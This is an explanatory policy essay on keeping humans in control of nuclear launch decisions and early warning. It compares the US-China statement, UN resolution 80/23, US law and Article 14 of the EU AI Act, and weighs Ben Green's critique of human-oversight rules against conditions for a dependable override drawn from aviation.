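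China has accepted a narrower statement. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement is not legally binding. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House at the time, told ChinaTalk that he wouldn't call it an agreement, though he considers it a success that both governments published the same sentence in their own summaries of the meeting. In July 2026 Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, said that the major nuclear powers had still not held sustained talks on how to put human control into practice.

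Congress wrote a related principle into law in 2024, declaring that American policy is to keep AI from compromising "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This policy statement is for American agencies, and a later Congress can change it. Kimball still cited it in 2026 but considers changeable national policies inadequate.

The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), or resolution 80/23, which Mexico proposed. In it the Assembly demands human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command, control and communications, whether or not the system uses AI. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies stating that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The resolution isn't legally binding, but it put the subject on the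 agenda for the Assembly's 2026 session. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons made a similar appeal that December, at a conference the nuclear powers did not attend.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 is far more specific about the human overseer. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, policing and medical devices. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The rules for most high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November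 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A delay would not change Article 14's requirements. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it does not apply to a missile-warning centre.

### Why no nuclear power voted for the resolution

The Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, the nine opponents were France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, Israel, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained.

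The only reason France, Britain and the United States gave for opposing the resolution, in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), was that it did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. They then repeated their own promise of human control. The resolution mentions benefits only for disarmament, such as checking that countries have given up weapons, so the complaint is accurate if the three governments meant benefits for early warning or command. But it is a weak reason to oppose a text that asks for human control of AI and doesn't ban it, and Australia voted in favour despite making much the same complaint.

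Russia objected to the resolution as a whole. In UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), its delegate called the resolution premature because countries had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, so any commitment would be open to different interpretations. He also said such sensitive matters belonged mainly in talks among nuclear states, as part of wider discussions on strategic stability.

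The point about definitions has some merit. Switzerland voted for the resolution but said the text ignored what was specific about ensuring human control of nuclear weapons (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Definitions have also been a problem in the much longer talks on autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that most states in those talks now accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but disagree on whether international law already requires it. Still, the resolution asks countries to develop "common understandings", which is how they would arrive at a definition. Russia itself used the undefined idea in May 2026, when it told the treaty conference that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

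India said it abstained because the subject needed more discussion, AI might improve nuclear command and control, and nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. It added that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. It repeated this at the UN on 19 October 2026, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that Pakistan thought the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear states manage and disclose their systems. It says China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states.

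These governments were resisting outside scrutiny of everything that happens before a launch decision, including early warning. None of them argued that a machine should make the decision itself. The Assembly also voted separately on the paragraph most relevant to the 1983 false alarm, which warns that AI could produce misleading outputs with catastrophic results. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* records 104 votes for the paragraph, 7 against and 47 abstentions, less support than the resolution as a whole received. Switzerland abstained on the paragraph in committee, partly because the wording might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

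### What the texts leave out

The Soviet Union of 1983 could have signed the US-China statement without changing anything, because people already judged its warnings and would have made any decision to launch. Petrov would still have had only minutes to decide, no radar confirmation and perhaps a protocol that told him to rely on the computer readouts. The decision would also have remained under human control if a leader had believed a false alarm and ordered a launch.

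The table compares what each text offers a warning officer in Petrov's position.

| Text | Time to judge | Evidence beyond the machine's | Freedom to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution 80/23 | Expresses concern about shorter response times but sets no minimum | Expresses concern about misleading output but requires no second source | Demands "oversight" without defining it |
| US-China statement | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
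| US statement of policy, 2024 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| American, British and French promise | Nothing | Nothing | Keeps a person involved in "informing" the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (not military) | No minimum | Information about the system's limits, but rarely a second source | An explicit power to disregard or reverse the output |

The American, British and French promise is more useful than the US-China statement because it includes the word "informing", and telling a president that missiles are coming informs his decision. But a person can help inform the president without judging whether the warning is real. Strategic Air Command's duty officer before June 1980 only relayed the warning, yet would have counted as a human in the loop. It has also been hard to get the wording into other agreements. Kimball notes that it appeared in the first draft of an American-led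 declaration on military AI in 2023, but that the published versions omit it.

McGuire says that AI will greatly benefit early warning and that keeping it out of nuclear command and control altogether would be "profoundly wrong". The narrower promise, which covers only the final decision, allows for those benefits, and China was willing to make it. A promise about warning would be harder to agree on, because governments would have to reveal something about how their warning systems work. But McGuire's argument is only a reason to allow AI into the warning centre. Once it is there, the officer has a greater need for time and independent evidence, because people check a machine less carefully when it is usually right.

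Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, and proposes that software used for early warning also have no physical connection to the systems that launch missiles. This would prevent an automatic launch, but a false warning could still reach the president through people who believed it.

### Ben Green's objection

Ben Green, an American technology policy researcher, makes a more basic criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that rules of this kind depend on oversight that people mostly can't provide. He surveyed 41 policies on government algorithms, such as algorithms that help judges assess which defendants are likely to reoffend. Some of the policies forbid fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may reject the algorithm's recommendation, and some require the human contribution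 to be "meaningful".

Green argues that all three approaches depend on officials recognising when the algorithm is wrong, and that research gives little reason to expect this. Telling officials that they have discretion doesn't enable them to use it well. People follow bad advice, reject good advice, and often make the results worse when they intervene.

His other criticism is that requiring oversight makes a faulty system look safe even when the oversight doesn't work. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend by pointing out that a person has the last word. When something goes wrong, the agency can blame that person, so the law makes the operator a moral crumple zone.

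Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports whatever human oversight it proposes. The public would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it. An agency that could not show that its overseers catch errors would have to change the system or do without it. Green does not conclude that governments should remove the person overseeing the algorithm.

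Defenders of human control can reply that a rule is still useful when it only sets an expectation. Australia's delegate called resolution 80/23 a "demand signal". RSIS expects the resolution to give countries a place to develop shared norms gradually, but acknowledges that they have yet to settle what counts as control or oversight. Defenders can also point out that training and better information about when to doubt the machine both improved people's results in the experiments described earlier. Article 14 at least requires designers to take automation bias into account.

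Their best reply is that a nuclear launch differs from the decisions Green studied. A judge who wrongly overrides an algorithm can do as much harm as one who wrongly follows it, but launching on a false alarm is much worse than failing to launch early in a real attack. A human veto can therefore help even if the person has no skill at telling false alarms from real ones. With the invented losses used earlier, a country that launched on every calm-day alarm would lose an average of about 99,000 units per alarm. If a president decided each time by tossing a coin, the average loss would fall to about 50,000.

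The same numbers also support Green. By the earlier calculation, never launching on warning would result in a loss of only about 94 units per alarm. A veto makes launch on warning less dangerous, but it can also make that policy look acceptable when a safer one is available. A government that defends launch on warning by saying that a human will always decide should have to show how often such humans decide correctly.

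The reply also works much better for a president than for a warning officer. The president's veto prevents something irreversible, but the officer mainly provides information, and his reports would be worthless if he decided by coin toss. Requiring a human to judge warnings is therefore worthwhile only if he is good at it.

### Conditions for a dependable override

Green's demand for evidence can become a set of tests for a warning service. Aviation comes closer to passing them than other sectors, but it doesn't pass them all.

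The officer needs enough time to use his judgement. A service can time officers in exercises to find out how much they need, then check whether the real procedure allows it. The Patriot crew's single minute and Keinan's experiment on stress show why this matters. Designers also tend to be too optimistic about how operators will respond. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond quickly and correctly to a fault in the flight-control software, but had not tested them with the other alarms that the fault set off.

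When time is short, aviation rules usually settle the decision in advance. Before take-off, pilots calculate a speed above which they will normally continue even if an engine fails, so they don't have to weigh the options on the runway. They are expected to start following a collision-avoidance command within about five seconds, and in 2003 the UN's aviation agency made clear that they must follow it even if a controller contradicts it. These rules work because the right response is known in advance. For missile warning, the corresponding rule would be to report every alarm and never launch on a warning alone. Without such a rule, the three minutes in Blair's timetable fail the test, because they end before radar can contribute anything.

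The operator also needs evidence that the machine did not use. This condition has the strongest support, because separate sensor data exposed the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980. An examiner could test for it by hiding the computer's verdict and asking what evidence the operator still has. Airliners carry several sets of instruments for this reason, but the 737 MAX software pushed the nose down based on a single sensor, and the pilots' manuals did not explain the software before the first crash. Boeing later made it compare two sensors. Article 14 applies a version of this condition to remote face recognition by requiring two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. But both people may be looking at the same misleading photograph, so the second person does not necessarily add evidence.

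Clear authority is easier to provide. American regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and allow the pilot to break any flight rule as far as an emergency requires. The regulator can then ask for a written report. Ambiguous rules contributed to the Überlingen collision. A missile-warning service could ask each of its officers privately what they may do with an alarm they doubt. If their answers differ, the authority isn't clear. Petrov's unit would probably have failed this test, since historians still disagree about what his instructions allowed.

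Practice has to include true alarms as well as false ones, because people often miss things they rarely see. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. To counter this, airport X-ray machines sometimes insert a fake image of a weapon into the scan of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener noticed it, and afterwards display a message that it was a test. After the false alarm of 1979, a missile-warning service would have to run such tests on a separate simulator.

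Airline pilots regularly practise emergencies in simulators, but the training can leave out the one they later face. American airlines did not have to include full stalls until 2019, ten years after the crew of Air France 447 failed to recover from one. To avoid this gap, a warning service would have to train its officers on faults they had never seen before.

Organisations can learn from honest mistakes if they protect the people who make them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Denmark changed its law in 2001 to protect air traffic controllers who report errors. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an aviation industry working group, reports rose from 15 in the previous year to 980. The rise shows that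 controllers had been keeping quiet, but not that they then made fewer errors. The protection should not cover recklessness or an officer who repeatedly confuses drills with real events. Nuclear services have a poor record on such protection, as Petrov's reprimand and the cheating by American missile officers show.

The last condition is a published record of overrides, which outsiders need in order to check whether the other conditions are met. California offers a partial model. For years it required companies testing self-driving cars to report each time the automation failed or a driver had to take over, and it published the results. The figures were poor for comparing companies, which tested on different roads and judged differently when a takeover was necessary. Aviation investigators publish detailed accident reports, but nobody publishes a full count of the warnings that pilots ignored,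 rightly or wrongly.

Missile-warning services could publish more than they do. In 1980 Hart and Goldwater published the number of American warning conferences over 18 months, which would do little to help an enemy deceive the sensors. A useful record would also include how long each alarm lasted, whether any officer disagreed, and what kind of evidence resolved it. It would need officers' scores on simulated attacks too, since they have never faced a real one. Where the details must stay secret, legislators with security clearance could review them.

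Resolution 80/23 asks nuclear states to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about how they keep human control, and Kimball wants them to report regularly to an international group of experts. Either would be a natural place to present such figures. A report stating only that a human remained in the loop would not show whether that person could recognise a false alarm.
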